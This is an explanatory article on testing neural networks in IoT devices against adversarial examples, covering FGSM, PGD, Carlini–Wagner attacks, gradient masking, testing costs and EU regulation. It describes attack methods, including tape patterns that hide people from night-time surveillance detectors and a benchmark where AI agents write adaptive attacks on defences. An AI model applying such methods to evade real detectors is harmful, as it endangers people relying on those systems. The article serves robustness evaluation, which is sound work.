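# Robustness Testing of Deep Learning in Internet of Things Devices: The Cost of Evaluation and the Attacks That Are Practical

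## Neural networks in IoT devices and the inputs that fool them

Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as doorbells, thermostats, security cameras, fitness bands and factory monitors, combine a sensor, a small computer and usually a network connection. Many of them now run a neural network, a program that turns raw measurements into a decision, such as "person" or "no person". Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted using labelled examples. A small, deliberate change to the measurements can turn a right decision into a wrong one. Robustness testing tries to measure how easily this happens, usually by attacking the network and counting how often it fails.

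The consequences of a failure depend on the device. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) includes vehicle autopilots, face recognition on phones and traffic systems among the uses where safety or security depends on the network's output. Less is at stake with a person detector in a lift lobby, but it is simple enough to follow from end to end.

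### From sensor to action

Small neural networks that detect people can run on microcontrollers, single-chip computers with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. *Wake Vision* (Banbury, Njor and colleagues, 2024) describes using them to sense whether anyone is in a room, to control heating and light, or to stay on all day so that a more power-hungry system can sleep until somebody appears. The reference model in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), a shared set of test tasks for such chips, takes up 325 KB and classifies about 86% of its test images correctly.

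Pimpalkar and Niture (2024), in *Towards Contactless Elevators with TinyML using CNN-based Person Detection and Keyword Spotting*, built a prototype panel that calls a lift without a button. Its camera delivers five grayscale frames a second. Software converts a frame to 96 × 96 pixels, so the network receives 9,216 brightness values. Quantisation (storing and computing a network in low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers) helped the network fit into the required 250 KB but lowered its accuracy from 83.89% to 80.34%. After about 740 milliseconds, the network returns a score between −127 and +127. The panel converts the score to a percentage and compares it with a threshold of 59%, which the builders found by trial and error. If the score is above the threshold, a status light turns green and the panel waits for a spoken floor number to pass on to the lift's controller. Otherwise, it processes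 another frame.

An attacker can interfere at several points along this path. The scene in front of the lens is the most exposed, since anyone can walk into it. *TinyML Security* (2024) notes that small sensing devices in general are exposed in this way because they take input directly from the physical world, while users reach most other models only through a software interface. The next point is the wiring between camera and chip. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has temporary physical access to the device, bypasses the camera and feeds their own digital signals into the chip. The last point is the list of 9,216 numbers in memory, just before the network processes it.

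Most published attacks change the input values directly rather than the scene, as Costa and Pinto (2024) observe in *David and Goliath*. This is convenient for a tester, because every change reaches the network exactly as computed. A change to the scene has an effect only if it survives the lens, the sensor's noise, the reduction to 96 × 96 pixels and the rounding to 8 bits. Attackers who can rewrite the network's weights are a different problem, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) exclude them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because such attackers could trivially bypass any defence against altered inputs.

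### Adversarial examples and how to count them

A network receives a list of numbers x, whose correct label is y, and gives it the label f(x). An adversarial example is a changed input x′ = x + δ for which f(x′) ≠ y, although the perturbation δ is small. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the network classify the original x correctly. If the network was already wrong, the attack has achieved nothing.

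A norm measures how small a perturbation is by reducing the whole list of changes to a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the list. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm counts how many numbers have changed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size that a test allows, and a claim that a model is "robust" means little unless it states both the norm and ε. Huckelberry and colleagues chose the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255, which lets all the pixels change at once, each by up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

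The budget is based on the assumption that such a small change leaves the true answer the same, since a picture of a person with slightly different pixels still shows a person. Real attackers do not keep to such budgets, and Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-bounded testing is "highly limited". They still defend it because a model that fails under these restricted conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, although a model that passes may still fail in the field.

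Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a label chosen in advance, such as "slow" for a stop sign. Bai and colleagues prefer targeted attacks for evaluation because an untargeted attack can succeed through a minor error, such as labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman. For a person detector the distinction disappears, because there is only one wrong label, but the direction of the error matters. A burglar wants the device to miss a person who is present, while a prankster wants it to report a person who is not. Pooling the two errors in a test may hide the one that matters to the owner.

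Testers must also state what they can read from the model. Researchers use several sets of terms for this, and Costa and Pinto's is common in work on microcontrollers.

| Access | What the tester can read | On the lift panel | Costa and Pinto's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and gradients | The model file | White-box |
| Score-based | The score of each class | The value from −127 to +127 | Gray-box |
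| Hard-label | The final label only | The colour of the status light | Black-box |

An outsider who meets a finished product usually has hard-label access at best. Huckelberry and colleagues, for example, give their attacker little more than the voltage on a "detect" pin. Carlini and colleagues advise against restricting the attacker this way in tests. They cite the principle, held by cryptographers since the 1880s, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not hold.

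Researchers report the result of a robustness test as either robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves the attacker's goal. For example, Huckelberry and colleagues attacked an 8-bit person detector within a budget of 0.03, and its accuracy fell from 86.1% to 73.4%, which is the robust accuracy. The success rate is roughly 15%, because accuracy fell by 12.7 of the original 86.1 percentage points. The same experiment can therefore sound mild or severe depending on the figure quoted, and readers can compare the two only if they know the clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered inputs).

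### The fast gradient sign method

That result came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the oldest attack that needs little computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) named it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and its derivation takes only a few lines.

Training relies on a loss, J(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives a poor answer for input x with correct label y. Training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights to bring the loss down. An attack does the opposite: it holds the weights fixed and changes the input to push the loss up. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, g = ∇ₓJ, gives for each of the n input numbers the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. For a small perturbation δ,

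J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The best choice for each term is therefore to go to the limit in whichever direction raises the loss: +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Written for all the inputs at once, this gives

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Computing it takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. Stronger gradient attacks repeat both passes many times.

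A linear model shows how small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose that a score is the weighted sum of 100 inputs, that every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and that each input can change by at most ε = 0.03. Raising each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering each that has a negative weight by ε adds 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003 to the score per input, or 0.3 in total. Making the opposite changes lowers the score by 0.3. If the model reports a person whenever the score is above zero, an image that scores 0.2 is a fairly clear "person", but the opposite changes lower its score to −0.1 and the model no longer reports one, even though no input has moved by more than 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score can shift by ε·m·n. The achievable shift therefore grows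 as images get larger, even if the limit per pixel stays the same.

Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score much less. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.03, each input still contributes 0.003, but the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.003 × √100, or 0.03, a tenth of what the attack achieves. Flipping the image that scored 0.2 would take a shift nearly seven times the typical one. Matching the attack exactly would require all 100 tosses to fall the right way, which has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰.

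The gap widens with the number of inputs, n, because the deliberate shift grows in proportion to n while the random shift grows only in proportion to √n. For the lift panel's 9,216 pixels, the ratio is 96. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a matching result for classifiers with a flat decision boundary. In d dimensions, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to cause an error, up to a constant factor that depends on how reliably the noise must cause errors. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 inputs, where the factor is at least 15.

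Training on random noise evidently does little to protect a network from adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from images with random noise of size ε on every pixel, and it still misread 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. The perturbation was large, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, though people can still read such digits.

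It is less certain that linearity explains the weakness of deep networks. For logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error from 1.6% to 99% on telling threes from sevens. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to have the same problem. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on real networks and found more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the argument predicts. A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents this as at least one of the causes, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*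 (2026) still treats the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. Testers can use FGSM without knowing the cause, because it needs only the gradient at one point and they can check directly whether the resulting image changes the label.

### Unreliable devices and devices under attack

People worry that IoT devices will fail under conditions nobody arranged, such as noise, poor light, odd angles or an ageing sensor, and that somebody will make them fail on purpose. These are problems of reliability and security respectively, and they call for different tests.

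The person detectors of Banbury and colleagues show that a model can be unreliable without an attacker. Their F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed people and false alarms, was 0.91 when a person filled more than 60% of the image and 0.59 when a person filled less than 10%. The score fell because the training set, by default, leaves out people who cover less than 5% of the picture. A lighting controller with such a model could work well for someone at the door but leave someone at the far end of a hall in the dark. Compression can add failures that tests on unaltered images do not reveal. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of an image classifier to 4 bits and lost less than one point of accuracy on ordinary photographs, but 5.6 points on photographs with severely altered contrast.

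Some attacks cause security failures by hiding people from the detectors used with surveillance cameras. Night-time cameras light the scene with near-infrared lamps around the lens, whose light is invisible to people. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, noticed that clothes lose nearly all their colour and texture under this light, so the detector has learned from rather uniform figures. Retro-reflective tape sends the lamp's light straight back and appears white to the camera, while black insulating tape appears dark. The researchers searched by computer for an arrangement of light and dark patches that would hide a person from the detector, without knowing its weights, and then reproduced it in cheap tape on real clothes. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated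 surveillance cameras*, similarly hid people from a daylight camera's detector with a printed patch held in front of the body.

A tester can measure reliability by collecting images of the conditions the device will meet and counting the errors, but this kind of sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion cases, and a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attack-based test searches for such failures, as an adversary would, so Carlini and colleagues recommend these tests even where no attacker is likely. If a determined search within some range of inputs finds nothing, accidents within that range are improbable too.

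Dusk, or a person forty metres away, changes pixel values by far more than 0.03, so a good score against perturbations limited to that size is not evidence that a device can handle either condition. A device that has to work at night and also resist intruders needs to be tested against both small perturbations and these larger changes.

### Why a failed attack proves little

True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. With ε = 8/255, each of the lift panel's 9,216 pixels can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted versions of a single frame has more than 11,000 digits, too many to try. Doldo and colleagues describe the exact check as computationally intractable in general, so testers instead use an attack to try a tiny selection of perturbations that they hope is well chosen.

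The two possible outcomes of an attack do not carry equal weight. If it finds an adversarial example within the budget, the matter is settled for that input. Anyone can feed the altered image to the model and watch it fail, and it makes no difference how crude the method was. If the attack finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist among the versions that it never tried. The test nevertheless has to count the input as robust. Every mistake of this sort inflates the score and none deflates it, so for a given set of test inputs

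true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy measured by attack.

Measured robustness is an upper bound on a model's true robustness. Running another attack can lower the figure but never raise it, and an attack that is faulty, hurried or unsuited to the model makes the figure too high. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it means that no attack works, which no list of failed attacks can establish. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) suggests a partial check, which is to build a version of the model that certainly has adversarial examples and see whether the attack finds them. If it misses them, its failure to find others is not evidence that none exist.

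Some methods can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given input, and the share of inputs with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. These proofs take a lot of computation, as Doldo and colleagues note. When no proofs are available, only the upper bound is known.

Testing a model with an attack can greatly overestimate its robustness. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a new attack with established ones on image classifiers. The largest gap was on a model that had already undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). With the same budget, the new attack gave a robust accuracy more than 22 points below that from a gradient attack repeated many times.

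Costa and Pinto report a starker case, on a person detector of the kind used in IoT devices. The full-precision model correctly classifies 91.3% of unaltered images, and two well-known hard-label attacks, Boundary Attack and GeoDA, left that figure unchanged. A tester who ran only those two could have reported that the model was immune to attack. But Square Attack, which uses the class scores, reduced accuracy to 37.6% with changes of about 0.01 per pixel.

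The 91.3% can be misleading even for a product that reveals only its final label and so hides its scores from attackers. The adversarial images exist whether or not a particular attacker can find them, and labels alone can be enough to find them. On an 8-bit detector from the same benchmark, the two hard-label attacks again achieved nothing. Huckelberry and colleagues also read only labels, but they reached 73.4% by using those labels to train an imitation of the model and running FGSM on the imitation.

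## Why the cost of a robustness test matters

Because measured robustness is only an upper bound on true robustness, a careful tester would run as many strong attacks as time and computing resources allow. Bai and colleagues argue that for IoT systems an attack's efficiency is as important as its strength. Whether they are right depends largely on who does the testing and what that person can access.

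### The argument for faster attacks

Networks in IoT devices are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Safety or security depends on some of these devices, so they need testing. Strong attacks are slow because they solve a new optimisation problem for every image, and they need access to the target model while they do it. Testers therefore need attacks that are both strong and fast. Bai and colleagues consider FGSM too weak for evaluation.

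Their evidence of vulnerability comes from attacks on research models that classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and a 50-class selection of larger ones, not from tests on IoT devices. Results on such tasks are a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular product is. Huckelberry and colleagues lowered the person detector's accuracy by at most 12.7 percentage points, but lowered that of a ten-class model by up to 47.3. They suggest that an attack has to change an image more to alter its label when there are only two classes. A manufacturer could find this reassuring, but the difference between the models is also a reason to test the product itself.

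A manufacturer can reasonably skip a robustness test for a device that guards little of value, even if it accepts that the model is vulnerable. A burglar can defeat a camera by covering the lens or cutting the power, and the money might do more good if spent on better passwords. The case for testing is stronger where one attack can be reused many times. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a number plate that hides the car from parking-fee detectors. They did not make such a sticker, but they point out that a single pattern could work on every device with the same model, and that many of these devices are difficult or impossible to update. Covering lenses, by contrast, means visiting each camera, and the owner is likely to notice.

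The claim that strong attacks are too slow is the weakest part of the argument. Manufacturers can run these attacks offline before a release, when no customer is waiting for an answer, and their models are small. A manufacturer that trained its own network also has the weights, so it can compute gradients on a workstation without using the device.

The timings that Bai and colleagues report support this objection. A thousand attacks took 0.7 seconds with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeated a smaller version of the FGSM step 20 times. The C&W attack, a slower method by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest change that works, took more than three hours. Their own method, a network trained to produce perturbations, took less than 0.01 seconds. Someone who tests a thousand images before a release gains nothing useful by saving less than a second, and even a three-hour test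 can run overnight. At the same speed, an attack that used 200 times as much computation as this PGD run would still finish a thousand images in 140 seconds. Speed matters far more to an attacker who has to alter live video between frames.

Lack of access is a problem for other testers. An independent laboratory, or a company that buys a camera module with the model already installed, may never see the weights. A trained attack generator only partly solves this, because it must first learn from the target. When Bai and colleagues had full access, they used the target's own responses to guide the training. Without it, they trained a substitute model to imitate the target's outputs and updated it alongside the generator. The tester therefore needs access during preparation instead of during the attack, and must still submit the finished images to the target to find out whether they work.

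If strong attacks were too slow, a tester could use more processors, stop working on each image as soon as the model misclassifies it, or test fewer images, instead of switching to a faster attack. Testing fewer images makes the result less precise, but by a calculable amount. If the measured robust accuracy is 70%, the 95% margin of error from sampling is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 9 points with 100. Sampling error is as likely to underestimate robustness as to overestimate it, whereas a weaker attack can only overestimate it, and by an unknown amount. A faster attack is therefore a good substitute only if it finds about as many failures as the slow one.

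### Five kinds of cost

Bai and colleagues compare the efficiency of attacks by running time alone. A tester also has other resources to consider, and a method that uses less of one may use more of another.

A pass is one forward or one backward run through the network, so FGSM takes two passes per image and 20 steps of PGD take 40. Passes take little time on a workstation, because a graphics processor can handle many images at once and a small network needs little arithmetic.

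In a query, the tester submits an input and reads the output, without access to gradients. The network still performs a forward pass, but a label shows only whether one particular change worked, whereas a gradient shows how to change all 9,216 pixels of the lift panel's image. Query-based attacks therefore tend to need many queries. Some products also limit the number of queries, such as a face-recognition lock that refuses further attempts after a few failures.

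The lift panel takes 740 milliseconds a frame, so a thousand queries would take more than 12 minutes, however powerful the tester's own computer was. On the fastest board that Huckelberry and colleagues used, the camera, rather than the chip, limited the test to 30 frames a second. A tester who has several identical devices can save time by running them in parallel.

Some methods require work before the first attack, such as training a generator or a substitute model. Tests on hardware also need equipment. Huckelberry and colleagues had to program an extra microcontroller to stand in for the camera. They could reuse that rig for other models, but a generator or substitute trained on one model may need retraining when the model changes. AdvGAN, an earlier generator, needed a separate copy for each target class. The running times that Bai and colleagues compare exclude training time.

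Robustness testing also takes expert time. An expert has to choose the attacks and their settings, notice when gradients are misleading, and design an adaptive attack if the model has a defence. A long run that needs no supervision takes little of the expert's time, but a generator that runs in milliseconds can take a lot if the expert then has to work out whether it failed because the model is robust or because the generator was poorly trained. For a small manufacturer without a specialist, expert time may be scarcer than computing time.

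These costs cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A manufacturer with the model file mostly uses passes and expert time, while an outside laboratory with a sealed product uses queries and device time, and may also spend time setting up a substitute model to reduce the number of queries.

### How versions and releases multiply the cost

A manufacturer usually has several models to test. It might sell a cheap camera with a small network and an expensive one with a larger network, and keep each network in 32-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit form, which makes six versions. A result for one precision may not hold for another. In Costa and Pinto's experiments, the Square Attack that reduced the full-precision person detector to 37.6% left the 8-bit version at 86.0%. The 8-bit model may be more robust, or the attack may only suit it badly, but either way a test of one version can't replace a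 test of the other.

The perturbation budget adds to the work as well, since an attack designed for one value of ε usually has to run again for the next. So does any firmware release that changes the weights, the compression or the way the software prepares an image. The total is

passes = inputs × passes per input × model versions × budgets × releases.

In an illustrative example with round numbers, a manufacturer tests 1,000 images at a single budget and allows 8,000 passes per image, enough for four gradient attacks of 1,000 steps each. Testing six model versions at each of 12 releases takes 1,000 × 8,000 × 6 × 12 = 576 million passes.

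| What the manufacturer tests | Passes or queries | At 10,000 passes a second | At 4 queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, one release | 8 million | 13 minutes | 23 days |
| Six versions, one release | 48 million | 80 minutes | 139 days |
| Six versions, 12 releases | 576 million | 16 hours | 4.6 years |

Both speeds are realistic. The PGD timing from Bai and colleagues comes to about 57,000 passes a second, well above the 10,000 assumed here. Four queries a second is roughly the speed of the slowest board Huckelberry and colleagues measured, which took 3.4 hours to answer 50,000 queries. Their fastest board would still need about eight months for the whole programme.

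The two time columns describe different tests. A tester limited to queries could not run gradient attacks and would look for a method that needed far fewer than 8,000 queries per image. There would also be no good reason to repeat the full test for a release that only fixed the Wi-Fi. Still, the example shows where efficiency matters. The manufacturer needs only 16 hours of computing across 12 releases, so a faster attack would hardly change its plans. For a laboratory that can reach the model only through the device, a method that needs 90% fewer queries could determine whether the test happens.

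A manufacturer with the model files can search for adversarial examples on the workstation and submit only the finished images to the device, one query each. At four queries a second, 1,000 images take about four minutes, and testing all six versions over 12 releases takes five hours. This checks whether the failures found on the workstation also occur on the device, but it will not reveal failures that occur only on the device.

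### What official rules and guidance require

Manufacturers may have to test robustness even if they are not convinced they should. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act are both relevant to the robustness of IoT devices, and in the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on attacks against machine learning. Neither the acts nor the guidance prescribes a particular robustness test.

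The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software whose expected use includes a data connection, which covers nearly all IoT products. Its official text on EUR-Lex requires manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. They must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The security requirements are general to all digital products and do not specify a list of attacks, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. Each manufacturer must assess its own product's risks and determine what those risks require.

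The Act also forbids the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how this applies to neural networks, since nearly all of them have adversarial examples and a manufacturer that tests thoroughly will know of some. Under a reasonable reading, the answer would depend on whether an attacker could use these examples in practice, which is harder to determine than whether they exist.

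The Act sets stricter checks for IoT products it classes as "important", including security cameras, smart door locks, baby monitors and many health-tracking wearables. Network intrusion detection systems belong to a higher class and need an assessment by an outside body. Companies that use bought-in components must take care that these do not weaken the product's security, and the Act's introductory notes on EUR-Lex mention additional security tests as one way to do so. A tester is most likely to lack the model's weights when testing a bought-in component.

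The EU adopted the Act in October 2024, but most of it applies only from 11 December 2027. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also covers products sold before the rest of the Act applies.

According to the notes on EUR-Lex, a software update counts as a "substantial modification" if it changes the product's purpose in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, or if it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. The manufacturer must then check compliance again and, where applicable, carry out a new conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a product meets the rules. A security patch that lowers the risk and does not change the product's purpose normally does not count. A retrained person detector is harder to classify because it has the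 same purpose as its predecessor but may be easier to fool, and the manufacturer can hardly find that out without a robustness test.

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. As the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises it, manufacturers should match how often they test to the risk, and should review whether new threats call for different tests instead of mechanically repeating the old ones. They need not repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification did not affect. They may also reuse risk assessments across a family of similar products if the differences do not affect security.

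This guidance could remove many of the illustrative manufacturer's 12 rounds of testing, because a release that does not change the model or its image processing gives no reason to attack the model again. It helps less with the six model versions. An attack can succeed against one precision and fail against another, so the manufacturer would need some evidence before treating the versions as equivalent. Technical standards may give more detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline scheduled the first of these standards for the third quarter of 2026.

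The AI Act deals with adversarial examples directly, but only in systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must deal with errors and faults, and separately with attempts by outsiders to manipulate the system. For the latter, they must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an academic analysis of these terms, also separates adversarial from non-adversarial robustness.

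Article 15 does not specify a test, a budget or a retesting interval. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage others to develop. Because the article requires consistent performance over the lifecycle, developers have a reason to retest after an update that affects the model, but they have to decide when and how.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will start to apply on 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules to these dates. Its preamble lists delays in preparing technical standards among the problems that made changes necessary.

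The same law narrows the range of devices affected. An AI system embedded in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The amended definition of that term covers systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but excludes those that serve only convenience, automation or user assistance. The contactless lift panel would probably fall outside the definition because it only replaces a button. A camera that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would have a much stronger claim to be a safety component.

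A device covered by both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act needs only one cybersecurity case. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. The accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately. The notes to the Cyber Resilience Act state that the risk assessment for these devices should take adversarial attacks into account, so it is difficult for a manufacturer to leave them out without explanation.

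NIST's guidance is voluntary. The March 2025 edition of its *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes possible defences and their limits. It sets no pass mark or timetable for retesting. A manufacturer can use it to decide which attacks to include in a risk assessment, but not how many passes or queries to run for each.

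## Gradient attacks and the cost of a thorough test

A tester who has the model file can run gradient-based tests, which range from FGSM, with two passes per image, to an ensemble of attacks that can take nearly 10,000. The longer tests exist because better attacks kept lowering published robustness figures, sometimes to zero.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image for the whole distance ε. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes it after each one. The update from step k to step k + 1 is

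xᵏ⁺¹ = P(xᵏ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵏ, y))),

where η is the step size and P is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget if a step has taken it outside.

Under an L∞ budget, the projection treats each pixel separately. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel must stay between 112 and 128. If every step raises its brightness, it reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the sign of the gradient changes because other pixels have changed, the brightness can move back down, which FGSM's single step does not allow. The projection also keeps every pixel between 0 and 255.

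A single run can get stuck at an image where no small step raises the loss, even though a better one exists elsewhere within the budget. Testers therefore often repeat the attack from several random starting points, called restarts, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. The most that one image can cost is

passes = 2 × steps × restarts.

A hundred steps from each of ten starting points take 2,000 passes. A tester can stop as soon as the model misclassifies the image, so only images that the model classifies correctly throughout need all 2,000.

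The number of passes is a poor guide to an attack's strength. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested several step sizes on an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ten steps of 4/255 (about 0.016) lowered the classifier's accuracy to 49.52%, while twenty steps of 0.003 lowered it only to 51.14%, despite using twice as many passes.

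Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so further steps are largely wasted. Their version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size itself, and the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps and later ones come at shorter intervals, so the attack searches widely at first and then makes finer adjustments.

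With the usual loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, where very large steps worked best.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

PGD fixes the budget and tries to raise the loss within it. The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score for class i, before it converts the scores to probabilities. In its untargeted form for the L2 norm, the attack minimises

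‖δ‖₂² + c · max(z_y(x + δ) − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ(x + δ), 0).

The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is the margin by which the correct class leads the best wrong class, and it falls to zero when a wrong class scores as high. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the attack keeps the change too small to alter the label, and if c is too large, the attack alters the label with a bigger change than necessary.

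The search is slow because the right value of c varies from image to image and is unknown in advance. The attack runs a full optimisation with one value, raises or lowers c according to the result, and repeats. Nine values of c with 1,000 steps each would take 18,000 passes per image, 450 times as many as 20 steps of PGD.

In return, one search covers every L2 budget, whereas PGD would need a separate run for each. If the smallest change the search finds for an image has size 0.4, the tester knows the image fails at a budget of 0.5 but has no evidence that it fails at 0.3.

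The margin can also replace the usual loss inside PGD, without a search over c. Gao and colleagues list such an attack as "CW". On the CIFAR-10 test images, it took 62 seconds and reduced accuracy to 49.95%, while ordinary PGD took 60 seconds and reduced it to 51.14%. "CW" in a table of results may therefore mean either the slow search or this faster variant.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

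PGD normally tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The network computes these probabilities from the raw scores with the softmax function, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). The gradient of the loss is then

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the network gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term nearly vanishes. This can happen without any gain in robustness. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct class 2 higher than the wrong one, which gives the correct class a probability of 88%. Multiplying both scores by 100 does not change the label of any image, but the probability of the wrong class drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero and PGD leaves the image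 where it started.

In 2019, Atzmon and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero for nearly every pixel, which made it look almost immune when Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change the predicted labels, ordinary PGD gave a far lower figure. Their full set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently used a better attack than plain PGD.

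Dividing the scores is a very simple adaptive attack, in which the tester finds out why the standard attack fails on a particular model and changes the attack to suit. Other defences take more work to attack. Some process the image with a step that has no useful gradient, which the tester has to replace with a smooth approximation. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs each time. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, which multiplies the passes by 20. The robust accuracy of one randomised defence fell from a published 52.8% to 26.3%. Compression can also mask gradients by rounding, even if nobody meant it as a defence.

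### Adaptive attacks written by AI agents

Working out why an attack fails takes expert time. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that simple algorithms such as PGD, which need little computation, break defences against adversarial examples far more effectively than any person could. The expert's main contribution is to give PGD a usable gradient.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of published defences, either the original research code or a reimplementation, and 24 tidier versions written as teaching exercises. An agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to complete four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, get FGSM to work, and extend FGSM to PGD. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack was less than half its accuracy on clean images.

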